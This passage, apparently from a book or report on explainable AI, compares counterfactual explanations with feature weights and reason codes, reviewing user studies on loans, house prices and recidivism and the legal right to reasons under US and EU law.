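These requirements can conflict. An explanation that changes only income is short, but Wachter and colleagues note that changing income and career together may be more realistic. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) proved in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that some combinations of requirements are impossible to satisfy. For example, no method can always find new values that guarantee a different decision whatever the person's other features are. They found that nearly all existing methods give a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the other features stay the same.

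### One value, a range or several options

A point counterfactual gives one alternative value, such as an income of $70,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as $70,000 or more. In a linear model, the range follows from the sign of the coefficient, but an applicant who sees only the single figure has to assume that a higher income would also be enough.

Ranges can cover several features at once. The refused applicant would qualify with any income of at least $57,500 and any card balance of at most 35 percent, because even the worst combination within these limits scores exactly 0. This gives the applicant more options than a single pair of values would. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found that ranges helped people estimate house prices, but the improvement from single values was not statistically significant.

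A range can also prevent a mistake when the model is complex. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favors people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who was told only that three years would have been enough might wait too long before applying again.

A lender can also offer several counterfactuals. The three that work for the refused applicant show that $25,000 of income, ten years in the job and 50 points of card balance are all worth the same, so a year in the job is worth $2,500 of income. The ratio between the coefficients 0.1 and 0.04 gives the same information, but most people would find the counterfactuals much easier to use. Lenders may object because a company that gives people enough counterfactuals will eventually reveal its model, as Barocas and colleagues warn.

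### Explaining by contrast

Supporters of counterfactuals often argue that they resemble the explanations people give each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. In one of his examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since it is a reason to do either.

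The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good explanation of an event cites a cause that has no counterpart in the case where the event didn't happen. Miller illustrates a similar idea with the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Faulty seals are a better explanation than oxygen, because there is oxygen at every launch. A coefficient is like the oxygen. The lender multiplies every applicant's income by 0.04, so this number can't explain why the lender refused one applicant and approved another.

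Miller also reviewed experiments that support this view. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second concentrated on the features that set the categories apart. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, people read about a man who died in a car crash and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change his route if they had read that he took an unusual one home, and the time if they had read that he left work early. Other studies found that people prefer to imagine changing deliberate choices rather than events outside anyone's control.

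A search for the nearest alternative ignores what was unusual or deliberate, so it may return a counterfactual that nobody would have thought of. Byrne (2019) argues in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that some counterfactuals help people much more than others, and that designers should learn from the ones people create themselves.

Van Bouwel and Weber, cited by Miller, don't accept that all explanations are contrastive, because they think people sometimes ask why out of simple curiosity, with no alternative in mind. Miller also distinguishes the alternative outcome a refused applicant might have in mind (approval) from a change in the causes (a higher income). Evidence that people think about alternative outcomes therefore doesn't show that they want to know the smallest change that would produce one. A table of contributions measured from the average approved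 applicant would also be contrastive, and it would show everything that set the refused applicant apart.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

An applicant who learns only that an income of $70,000 would have been enough doesn't know what else the model uses. Barocas and colleagues point out that the applicant may then change a feature the explanation never mentioned. For example, a new job at $70,000 would reset the refused applicant's years in the current job and leave the score at −0.2, so the lender would refuse again. If the raise came after two more years in the same job, $65,000 would be enough. The applicant also doesn't know that reducing the card balance to 10 percent would have worked without any raise.

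A counterfactual can leave out the most important reason for a decision. Suppose another applicant also scores −1, but has a past bankruptcy that takes 3 points off. The lender could truthfully give this applicant the same explanation about another $25,000 of income. But without the bankruptcy the score would have been +2, and a table of contributions would have made this obvious.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. Barocas and colleagues worry that explanations chosen because they are easy to act on will hide reasons like race and leave people believing that they could have controlled the result.

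A counterfactual also describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about someone's beliefs, which can be accurate even if the beliefs are false. For example, it can be true that a person would trust a friend less if the friend weren't a Capricorn, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy.

Counterfactuals therefore don't solve the problem of suppressors. In the diabetes model described earlier, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 after eating 30 units of carbohydrate has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82 percent chance of diabetes. The formula for the needed change gives (0 − 1.5) / −0.16, or about 9 units. If the patient had eaten about 9 more units of carbohydrate and had the same reading, the model would have put their chance at 50 percent. A patient could mistake this for advice to eat more carbohydrate even more easily than if they had seen only the negative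 weight, because a counterfactual is already phrased as something to do.

### Do counterfactuals change what people think causes what?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this kind of mistake. In their first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features. Some, such as an advanced degree, could plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, were more likely to result from a high salary, or, like owning an office plant, had no obvious connection with pay.

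One group heard nothing about an AI. Another learned that an AI had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each feature. For example, the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each feature to earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom to increase his salary.

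People who had seen the counterfactuals recommended the features significantly more strongly than either of the other groups did. Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals made people see the features as causes of a high salary, not just better predictors of it. The effect was small, and it didn't appear for an advanced degree or for working in a particular sector, which people already recommended strongly.

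Their second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the design but gave half of each group a note saying that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that a feature correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note added that these explanations were also about correlations. Without the note, the counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations. With it, recommendations fell to about the level of the group that had seen only the prediction.

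A lender or a hospital could easily add such a note. It would probably matter more in a hospital, because a patient wants to avoid the disease, not just the prediction.

Nobody in the experiments saw any weights, so the results don't show that counterfactuals are worse than weights in this respect. People who learned that the AI gave a large positive weight to office plants might have recommended a plant to Tom just as readily.

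## Do people do better with counterfactuals than with weights?

Most user studies of counterfactuals, like Tešić and Hahn's, compare them with roughly a prediction alone. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21 percent of which included any test with people. A few experiments have given some people weights and others counterfactuals, but their results differ on which works better.

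### Giving both groups the same information

Suppose the invented lender sent half of its refused applicants a list of each feature's contribution to their score, and told the other half what income would have been enough. The second group would easily do better when asked what income would have got them approved, because their letter stated the answer. For the same reason, the first group would do better when asked which feature had lowered their score most.

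The two letters can't contain exactly the same information, because the list leaves out the threshold and the counterfactual leaves out most of the features. A comparison is reasonably fair if both groups get information about the same predictions and then answer questions that neither explanation settles by itself. Many experiments don't meet this standard because the people without counterfactuals saw either no explanation or one with less information.

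In the fairer experiments, the weights are mostly SHAP values or importance rankings for complex models, not the coefficients of a linear model. SHAP values already account for the individual case and have a baseline, so they should be easier to use than the lender's raw coefficients.

### An experiment with four groups

The most direct comparison is the 2026 experiment on house prices by Röber and colleagues. They recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk, nearly all of whom reported having a degree. The AI was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used ten features of Dutch houses, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. Everyone saw the AI's predictions, either alone or with importance scores (SHAP values), point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

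Each counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. For an invented house of 120 square meters, the importance scores might show that living area added €30,000 compared with the average prediction. A point counterfactual might show that the prediction would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 100 square meters, and an interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 90 to 100. The point counterfactual works out to €2,500 per square meter, which is a weight with its units stated, at least for houses similar to this one.

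Participants did three tasks:

- For 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction and the explanation, then estimated the true price.
- For another 20, they saw neither, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. The answers and the explanation appeared afterwards.
- For a final 30, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. Three of the ten features were hidden for half of these houses.

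According to the paper's methods section, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of explanation, so the experiment compares different groups of people, with an average of 59 in each. Each person did repeated tasks with that one type. The abstract calls the design "within-subjects", but that would normally mean that everyone tried every type.

### Predicting the model

None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the AI's output in the second task. People saw each explanation only after they had answered, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier houses.

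Four years earlier, Warren and colleagues found a small benefit. Their 127 participants tested an app that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the units they had drunk, their weight and gender, how long they had been drinking and whether they had a full stomach. For 40 cases, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw the correct one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third saw only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any help.

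Over both halves, people who saw counterfactuals were right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent of the time for those who saw causal explanations and 59.0 percent for those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation, about two more correct answers in 40, was statistically significant.

This experiment did not test weights, because the sentence about John's 4 units doesn't show how much a unit counts. The counterfactual adds that one unit fewer would have been enough, but even with this extra information, the counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the causal group. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) reports that participants in another 2022 experiment, by Dai and colleagues, performed about equally well with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions of the outcome.

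Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared counterfactuals with weights. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether an area's main trees were spruce or fir. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four types: feature importance (how much each feature matters), feature contribution (how much each feature counted in this case), similar past cases, or a counterfactual. A final survey partly tested how well they understood the model.

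*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) summarizes results showing that, for reoffending, feature importance and counterfactuals improved understanding by similar amounts. This is probably the best evidence on whether counterfactuals teach people more about a model than weights do, and it suggests that they don't.

The type of counterfactual made a much larger difference in the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues. They gave 252 people explanations of refused loans, using either point counterfactuals (single values) or interval counterfactuals (ranges), and asked 12 questions. People had to choose which of three changes would most likely get an application approved, predict whether a new application would succeed, and identify which feature of an approved application would most likely cause a refusal if it changed slightly. Those given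 intervals averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those given single values. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a diagram had no significant effect on understanding, though people finished faster with diagrams (6.0 minutes) than with sentences (8.2 minutes).

The intervals did so well largely because they contained more of the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the point counterfactual gives an income of $854 and the interval gives $412 to $1,013. Someone judging an application with an income of $600 can see that it falls within the range, but with only the single value they have to guess whether $600 is close enough. Of the 125 people given single values, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the counterfactual, which is unreliable because a small difference can change the decision.

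This is a good reason for a lender to provide ranges. But participants could look at the range while they answered. The same kind of explanation gave no significant advantage in the house-price experiment two years later, when people had to predict the AI's output without seeing the explanation. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that coefficients helped people edit hotel reviews mainly while the highlights were on the screen.

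### Making better decisions

In the first house-price task, people saw the AI's prediction and the explanation while they estimated the true price. The table shows how much smaller their errors were than those of people with no explanation. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated after the researchers transformed the errors to reduce skew.

| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
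|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactuals | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | 0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only interval counterfactuals were significantly better than no explanation. The abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types" is too strong. Röber and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. The gap between intervals and single values is 0.041, a third of the gap between single values and no explanation, and even that larger gap was not significant. The results are compatible with all three types helping slightly and about equally.

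The paper is also unclear about the counterfactuals' target, which it gives first as €50,000 below the true price and, in the next sentence, as €50,000 below the predicted price. If the first is right, the counterfactuals may have given people a clue to the answer that the importance scores did not.

The benefit also didn't last. When people estimated true prices without the AI's help in the second task, the groups did not differ significantly.

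A larger experiment found no overall benefit from either type of explanation. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, asked 559 people to each rate how likely 30 defendants from the COMPAS data were to commit another crime before trial. One group had no model, and the others saw a model's risk score, alone or with an explanation.

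To present the weights, the researchers used SHAP values to list the features that raised the risk and those that lowered it, with the most important first. One group saw the full lists and another saw only the top feature from each. The counterfactual groups saw three altered versions of the defendant, each of which would have moved the score across the line between low or medium risk and high risk. Any of the model's six features could change for one group, while only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change for the other.

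People without the model were less accurate than the model was. The table shows how much of this gap each group closed.

| Shown with the model's score | Share of the gap closed (percent) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 |
| Full lists of features | 54 |
| Top feature from each list | 47 |
| Counterfactuals, any feature | 45 |
| Counterfactuals, three features only | 38 |

Every group with the model did better than the group without it, but no explanation significantly improved on the score alone. The lists of features did slightly better than the counterfactuals, though the paper doesn't report a direct test of that difference. The comparison is reasonably fair, because neither explanation reveals whether a defendant will reoffend. If anything, the counterfactuals gave people more to read, with three complete alternatives rather than two lists.

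Several participants complained that the counterfactuals were irrelevant or too far-fetched. One said they did not explain "why it decided the way it did". Others mentioned alternatives with very many convictions or extreme differences in age. The software had generated the alternatives at random to make them varied, and a search for the nearest alternative would probably have produced fewer far-fetched ones.

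Counterfactuals look much better in the Alien Zoo, a web-based game that Kuhl and colleagues designed to test them. Players must learn over repeated rounds how to get better results in an imaginary world where they have no prior knowledge to use. In 2023, Kuhl and colleagues reported that players who saw counterfactuals did better than players who saw no explanation, and also found the feedback more usable. An earlier experiment by the same group, described by VanNostrand and colleagues, used an abstract game to compare two ways of choosing the counterfactual. Players learned faster from the nearest alternative than from one that the researchers had required to be plausible, although plausibility is a standard requirement for counterfactuals.

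But the 2023 study compared its players with people who had no explanation. A counterfactual in such a game is also a suggestion for the next move, so it's unsurprising that it helped. Players who saw the weights might have improved just as much.

### Following the model at the right times

In the third house-price task, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI over themselves significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. Importance scores and point counterfactuals had no significant effect. The paper reports an effect of 3.989 in log-odds for intervals, which is an odds ratio of 54. This does not mean that people chose the AI 54 times as often.

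The effect disappeared for the houses with hidden features, where people in every group chose the AI more than half the time and at similar rates. Röber and colleagues conclude that the value of an explanation depends on how much information people have. But the effect may have disappeared simply because people who can't see three of a house's ten features have good reason to defer to an AI, whichever explanation they saw earlier.

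People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so following it more often was probably wise on average. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy or include homes for which it was badly wrong, like the three-bathroom apartment in the experiments on coefficients, so people could have been following it more regardless of how accurate it was.

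Wang and Yin examined this more closely in 2021, separating appropriate trust from trusting the model too much or too little, and testing whether explanations helped people recognize when the model was uncertain. A longer version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and covered simpler and more complex models. When people knew something about the subject, feature contributions met more of the researchers' three aims (understanding, awareness of uncertainty and calibrated trust) than the other explanations did, even when the model was complex. Counterfactuals had also improved understanding, so the advantage of feature contributions presumably came from the other two aims.

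Two years later, Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. When the model's prediction about a defendant was wrong, counterfactuals in which any feature could change were the only explanation that significantly improved people's ratings compared with the score alone. People shown these counterfactuals were also the only ones whose opinions of the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on the cases they saw.

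One participant said they usually lowered their own rating if a counterfactual showed that the model would have given a lower score to someone only slightly older. This comment suggests that counterfactuals might work by showing, as a list of features can't, that a case is close to the cutoff, where a model's decision is less certain.

The finding needs to be replicated, because the researchers tested four explanations on many outcomes and this result was significant only at the 5 percent level. But only people who saw the full lists of features had opinions of the model's fairness that matched how differently it had treated black and white defendants. An earlier experiment on diabetes is less encouraging for counterfactuals. As Warren and colleagues describe it, people who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the system better, but were no better at predicting what it would do and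 tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

### What people prefer

Warren and colleagues also asked participants to rate their satisfaction with the explanations on eight items, for a maximum total of 40. Counterfactuals averaged 27.8, no explanation 25.9 and causal explanations 22.8. Trust ratings followed the same order. People liked counterfactuals significantly more than causal explanations, although they predicted the app's answers about equally well with either. But counterfactuals were not rated significantly higher than no explanation, so the result mostly reflects the low ratings for causal explanations, which repeated a fact participants could already see.

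Marketing researchers have directly tested whether people prefer counterfactuals or weights. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used conjoint analysis in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*. In this method, people choose repeatedly between two products that differ in several ways, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each difference matters. The products in this study were explanations of why someone had seen an online advertisement or why a lender had approved or refused a loan. Each pair contained a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important features. The explanations also differed in how many features they mentioned and how specific those features were.

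For advertisements, the 216 people in the first study preferred a ranking of the features that led to the decision over a counterfactual. The model's estimates imply that an average person would choose the ranking about 77 percent of the time, other things being equal. In the second study, with 960 people, the preference was even stronger for approved loans. For a small loan, an average person would choose a ranking of features for and against the decision over a counterfactual about 86 percent of the time. Neither study found a significant difference for refused loans.

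This makes sense, because someone whose loan was approved has little use for knowing what would have led to a refusal. However, the results show only that refused applicants don't dislike counterfactuals, not that they prefer them. Participants were also imagining what a fictional customer would want, and they might answer differently if they had been refused a loan themselves, especially if they intended to apply again.

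People usually preferred explanations with six features to those with three. A long list of features can overload people, but a single counterfactual that mentions only income may seem insufficient to an applicant.

An earlier study by Le and colleagues, cited by Kuhl and colleagues, found that people considered counterfactuals more intuitive and useful than charts of importance scores. But in a later loan experiment, described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than people who saw feature-based ones. They also reported understanding the information about the AI less well than people who had the AI's help without an explanation. In written comments, eight participants found feature-based explanations helpful, and six said the same about counterfactuals.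 Twelve called rules useful and easy to understand, but another 12 said rules were hard to understand or gave no reasoning.

Part of the disagreement may come from which counterfactual people see. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) asked about 200 people to rate counterfactuals on several qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to bring about the promised result. Searching for the smallest change guarantees neither. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 64 percent of cases. A model of how people weigh the changes predicted their choices 84 percent of the time.

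*From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of smart home behavior in a study with 17 participants. When a resident could do something about the situation, the counterfactual was short and suggested what to do. When no one could change any of the relevant conditions, the two explanations differed only in their wording.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflicting results come from differences in the tasks. Counterfactuals did best when the explanation contained the answer or suggested the next move, as in the loan questions and the Alien Zoo. They did worse when people had to judge something the explanation could not settle, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The studies in which seeing coefficients helped people show the same pattern, so this weakness isn't specific to counterfactuals.

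People's knowledge of the subject matters too. Wang and Yin chose one task about reoffending and one about forests for this reason, and in a pilot study 83 percent of people said they knew more about reoffending. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, the only improvement in understanding on the forest task was that people who saw counterfactuals felt they understood the model better. The longer version of the study found that many explanations met none of the three aims when people knew little about the subject. Someone who knows that prior convictions are a sign of higher risk can check an explanation against that knowledge, but few people know enough about where spruces grow to do the same on the forest task.

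The Alien Zoo seems to contradict this, since its players know nothing about it beforehand. But they could act on an explanation, see the result and try again. Repeated practice may make up for a lack of knowledge, though refused applicants rarely get to practise this way.

Warren and colleagues found that the type of feature also matters. People made more accurate predictions about gender and a full or empty stomach, which had only two possible values, than about weight or drinking time. They also improved between the first 40 cases and the last 40, but only on the two-valued features. The researchers suspect that the number of values explains the difference, since the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different drinking times. A lender's customers might therefore learn more from an explanation about a past bankruptcy than from one about a card balance.

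This pattern doesn't favor counterfactuals over weights, because it was much the same whichever explanation people saw. But it could hide a difference between them. Five of the ten features in the house-price experiment, including living area and garden size, had many possible values. If people learn little about such features from any explanation, the groups will look more alike.

Researchers also use the same words for different measurements. "Understanding" can mean correctly predicting the model's output, estimating a house price more accurately or giving a high rating on a questionnaire, and the results of these measurements often differ. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes much of the conflict in this field to the lack of consistent definitions and evaluations. The participants differ too. In the house-price experiment, men made larger errors than women and chose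 the AI less often, and none of the other characteristics that Röber and colleagues recorded, such as education or experience with AI, fully explained this.

The context that came with the weights probably matters most for the lender. Wang and Yin's feature contributions were specific to each case. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each defendant with the average and sorted the features. These displays removed the problems of units and baselines that make raw coefficients hard to read, and people did about as well with them as with counterfactuals, or slightly better. None of these experiments compared people given a linear model's coefficients, score and threshold with people given a counterfactual. The lender's applicants would have to use the coefficients to calculate a counterfactual themselves, and people found that kind of task hard in the experiment by Rawshan and colleagues.

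## What should a person refused by a model be told?

Most participants in these experiments were giving advice, guessing a model's answers or playing a game. A refused loan applicant has more at stake and usually has less information. They may want to understand the decision, contest it, or improve their chances before applying again. Lenders rarely show applicants the whole model, because they treat it as a trade secret and worry that applicants will find ways to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

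This worry also limits how many counterfactuals a lender will give out. Each one reveals a point at which the decision changes, and four sufficiently different points are enough to work out the whole decision rule of a linear model with four features. An applicant to the invented lender could work it out from the three single changes that would reverse the refusal (in income, years in the job and card balance) and a fourth counterfactual that removes the missed payment and lowers the card balance to 50 percent.

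### Reason codes

Many lenders instead send reason codes, also called principal reasons, a short list of the features that counted most against the applicant, without numbers. The refused applicant's letter might list only "income" and "card balance".

The list of codes depends on the baseline, as contributions do. If the lender compared this applicant with first-time applicants instead of all applicants, the codes would be "missed payments" and "card balance". Someone who receives only the codes can't tell which comparison the lender made.

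Reason codes also leave out how much would have to change. An applicant who reads "income" doesn't know whether they need another $2,000 or another $50,000. A counterfactual supplies the figure, so it seems the better choice for anyone who plans to apply again, but only if they can act on the figure.

### What a counterfactual takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identified several assumptions behind this kind of advice. One is that people can change one feature without changing others. This assumption fails when someone gets a raise by changing jobs, because the move also resets their years in the current job.

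Data about other people doesn't necessarily show how much effort a change would take for a particular applicant. A refused applicant can't necessarily earn more just because incomes vary a lot between applicants. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of someone whose childcare duties rule out extra shifts. The same person might find it easy to use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card.

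Counterfactuals also assume the model will stay the same. Suppose the refused applicant takes two years to reach an income of $70,000 in the same job. Under the old model they would now score +0.2. But if the lender has refitted the model in the meantime and the income coefficient has fallen from 0.04 to 0.035, they score −0.15, and the lender refuses them again even though they met every condition in the letter.

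Barocas and colleagues also questioned whether increasing a favorable feature always raises the score, and whether a decision can only be yes or no. A lender might approve an applicant who barely reaches the threshold, but at a much higher interest rate.

Recourse researchers have tried to answer these objections with better algorithms for generating counterfactuals, and have proposed more than 350, according to Upadhyay and colleagues. Some restrict the search to combinations of features that resemble real cases. Others use a causal model to account for how features affect each other, such as a new job resetting the number of years in the current job. As with cc-Shapley, using a causal model requires someone to know first which features affect which.

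To measure effort, Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed asking people which of two features is harder to change. They then estimate a cost for each feature with the Bradley-Terry method, in which

probability that people call feature A harder than feature B = cost of A / (cost of A + cost of B)

If 75 percent of people say that raising their income is harder than lowering their card balance, raising income is scored as three times as hard. The number of pairs to compare rises from 6 for four features to 190 for twenty. If the answers come from a crowd, the scores are a poor guide to what a particular applicant would find hard.

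A tool called GAM Coach lets applicants specify which feature values they could reach and how hard each change would be, then searches for a plan that fits those limits. In user studies, people found it useful and preferred the personalized plans to the default ones. It works only for linear models or linear approximations, and it assumes that features change independently.

A lender can also add a safety margin to the target in case the model changes. A target of $75,000 instead of $70,000 would still have been enough after the refit described above. But every applicant then has to meet a higher target, including those who reapply before the model changes.

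None of these methods can account for a fact that neither the lender nor the applicant has entered. Upadhyay and colleagues designed three experiments to test what happens when such a fact matters.

### Planning around a timetable

Participants acted as college career counselors. In each task they saw the résumé of a student whom an employer had turned down for a paid internship. The résumé showed zero to five stars for each of four skills. Participants also saw an explanation of the refusal, presented as feedback from the hiring manager. They could then choose up to four courses for the student over the next three semesters, and each course would add one star to a skill.

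The instructions said that the students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out if they lost their homes. A good plan therefore had to get the student accepted quickly. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for a plan that failed.

The hidden model was a logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the four skills. It used only the stars, so neither the model nor the explanations accounted for the course timetable. In some tasks, the student could take the counterfactual's courses within two semesters. In others, they needed three, although a different combination would have worked in two. The timetables in those tasks also caused difficulty for people given reason codes, because there was no first-semester course for the most important skill.

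The first experiment compared a single counterfactual with reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. The second compared reason codes with a bar chart of the weights, without numbers. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals side by side. Each participant used both explanations in their experiment. After Upadhyay and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, the experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants. The table shows the averages, and the average number of semesters includes only successful plans.

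| Experiment | Explanation | Plans accepted (percent) | Semesters, no conflict | Semesters, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One counterfactual | 78.5 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| First | Reason codes | 77.2 | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Second | Bar chart of weights | 81.0 | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Second | Reason codes | 79.2 | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Third | Two counterfactuals | 88.1 | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Third | Reason codes | 72.3 | 2.01 | 2.36 |

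In the first experiment, counterfactuals and reason codes got students accepted at almost the same rate, though the researchers had expected counterfactuals to do better. Counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans when the timetable fitted the advice, but much slower ones when it didn't. In the second case, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so about 90 percent of these took three, compared with about 47 percent for reason codes. The effect size for this difference was 0.61, and the researchers counted 0.5 as large.

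People's comments help explain this. Most followed the counterfactual exactly. With reason codes, they typically began with the most important skill and moved on to the next if the courses came too late. They also mentioned time more often than with the counterfactual.

Showing people the size of the weights as well as the ranking of features didn't help. In the second experiment, the bar chart made no significant difference to acceptance, and plans took slightly but significantly longer when the timetable conflicted with the explanation (an effect of 0.27). Some participants saw that one skill was about twice as important as the others and gave it more courses, even if that meant waiting for them. This is one of the few direct tests of whether adding the size of the weights helps.

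Showing two counterfactuals got significantly more students accepted than giving reason codes (an effect of 0.51). In the third experiment, some timetables fitted only one of the two counterfactuals. In these cases most people chose the faster option, and the average was 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when neither counterfactual fitted, nearly everyone still followed one of them, and some said they had no choice.

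Which explanation was better in that situation depends on how bad a delay is compared with another refusal. If acceptance rates under conflict were close to the overall rates in the table, about 46 percent of the plans made with reason codes succeeded within two semesters, compared with about 4 percent of those made with two counterfactuals. But 28 percent of the reason-code plans failed completely, compared with 12 percent of the counterfactual plans. A student about to lose their home might prefer reason codes, while someone who can wait would prefer counterfactuals.

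In all three experiments, between 74 and 76 percent of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, usually because it was more specific or easier to use. When they answered, they could see a résumé and both explanations but no timetable, so they may not have been thinking about the cases in which specific advice had misled them. Those who preferred reason codes often said that these left them more choice.

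The reason codes in these experiments were unusually easy to act on. All four features were measured in stars and every course added one star, so a course helped most in the skill with the largest weight. In the loan model, ranking features by weight would put missed payments first, but removing the missed payment alone would not reverse the refusal. Real reason codes rank features by how much they counted against the applicant, which may have little to do with how easily the applicant can improve them.

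The participants were also advising invented students, with a few cents at stake, and the researchers had designed the students' timetables to conflict with the counterfactuals. The experiments show that specific advice can stop people from looking for a better option, but not how often this happens to real applicants. Upadhyay and colleagues are probably right that models leave out far more circumstances in real life. But applicants know their own circumstances better than a participant knows an invented student's, and may be quicker to reject advice that doesn't suit them.

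### Giving people more room

A range of acceptable values might leave people more freedom than a single target. In the 2024 experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people did significantly better with ranges than with single values on all three kinds of question. One kind was about which feature of an approved application is most sensitive to a small change. This matters to applicants waiting for a decision. For example, someone who has just paid down a card may need to put off a large purchase.

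Ranges also made people more confident. When people predicted the outcomes of four applications, those given ranges chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely" for an average of 2.17 of the four, compared with 1.31 for those given single values. The difference appeared with tables and sentences but not with diagrams. People given ranges were also much more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the decisions slightly more.

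Confidence can be harmful if it leads an applicant to spend a year on a change that won't work. Somewhat reassuringly, VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who were more confident, or who felt they understood the system better, also tended to answer more questions correctly. Together, the two ratings accounted for 24 percent of the variation in scores. But ranges raised confidence, felt understanding and scores alike, so part of this link may reflect the difference between the two groups. The link doesn't necessarily mean that people given the same explanation could tell how well they had understood it.

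The ranges in this experiment came from a method that guarantees approval for any combination of values inside them. Some other methods for complex models don't, so an applicant could bring every value into its range and still be refused. With a linear model, the lender can easily check that the ranges guarantee approval, because the worst combination always has each value at one end of its range.

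VanNostrand and colleagues didn't include any circumstances the model left out, and Upadhyay and colleagues didn't test ranges. People might follow a range as rigidly as a single value if they couldn't achieve any value in it. In written answers, participants in the 2024 study also wanted a justification for the explanation, which neither a value nor a range provides.

### The right to reasons in the United States

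In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons, usually given as reason codes. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so it doesn't depend on regulators' guidance about how to apply the Act to complex models.

The Act requires the lender to give reasons for its decision, and these may differ from the changes that would most easily get the applicant a different decision. If a letter to the applicant with a past bankruptcy mentioned only income, it would leave out the main reason, so it would probably not satisfy the Act.

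A list of reasons can also help the applicant spot a mistake in the lender's records, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. A counterfactual about income would not reveal that error.

### Why a formula is not enough in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

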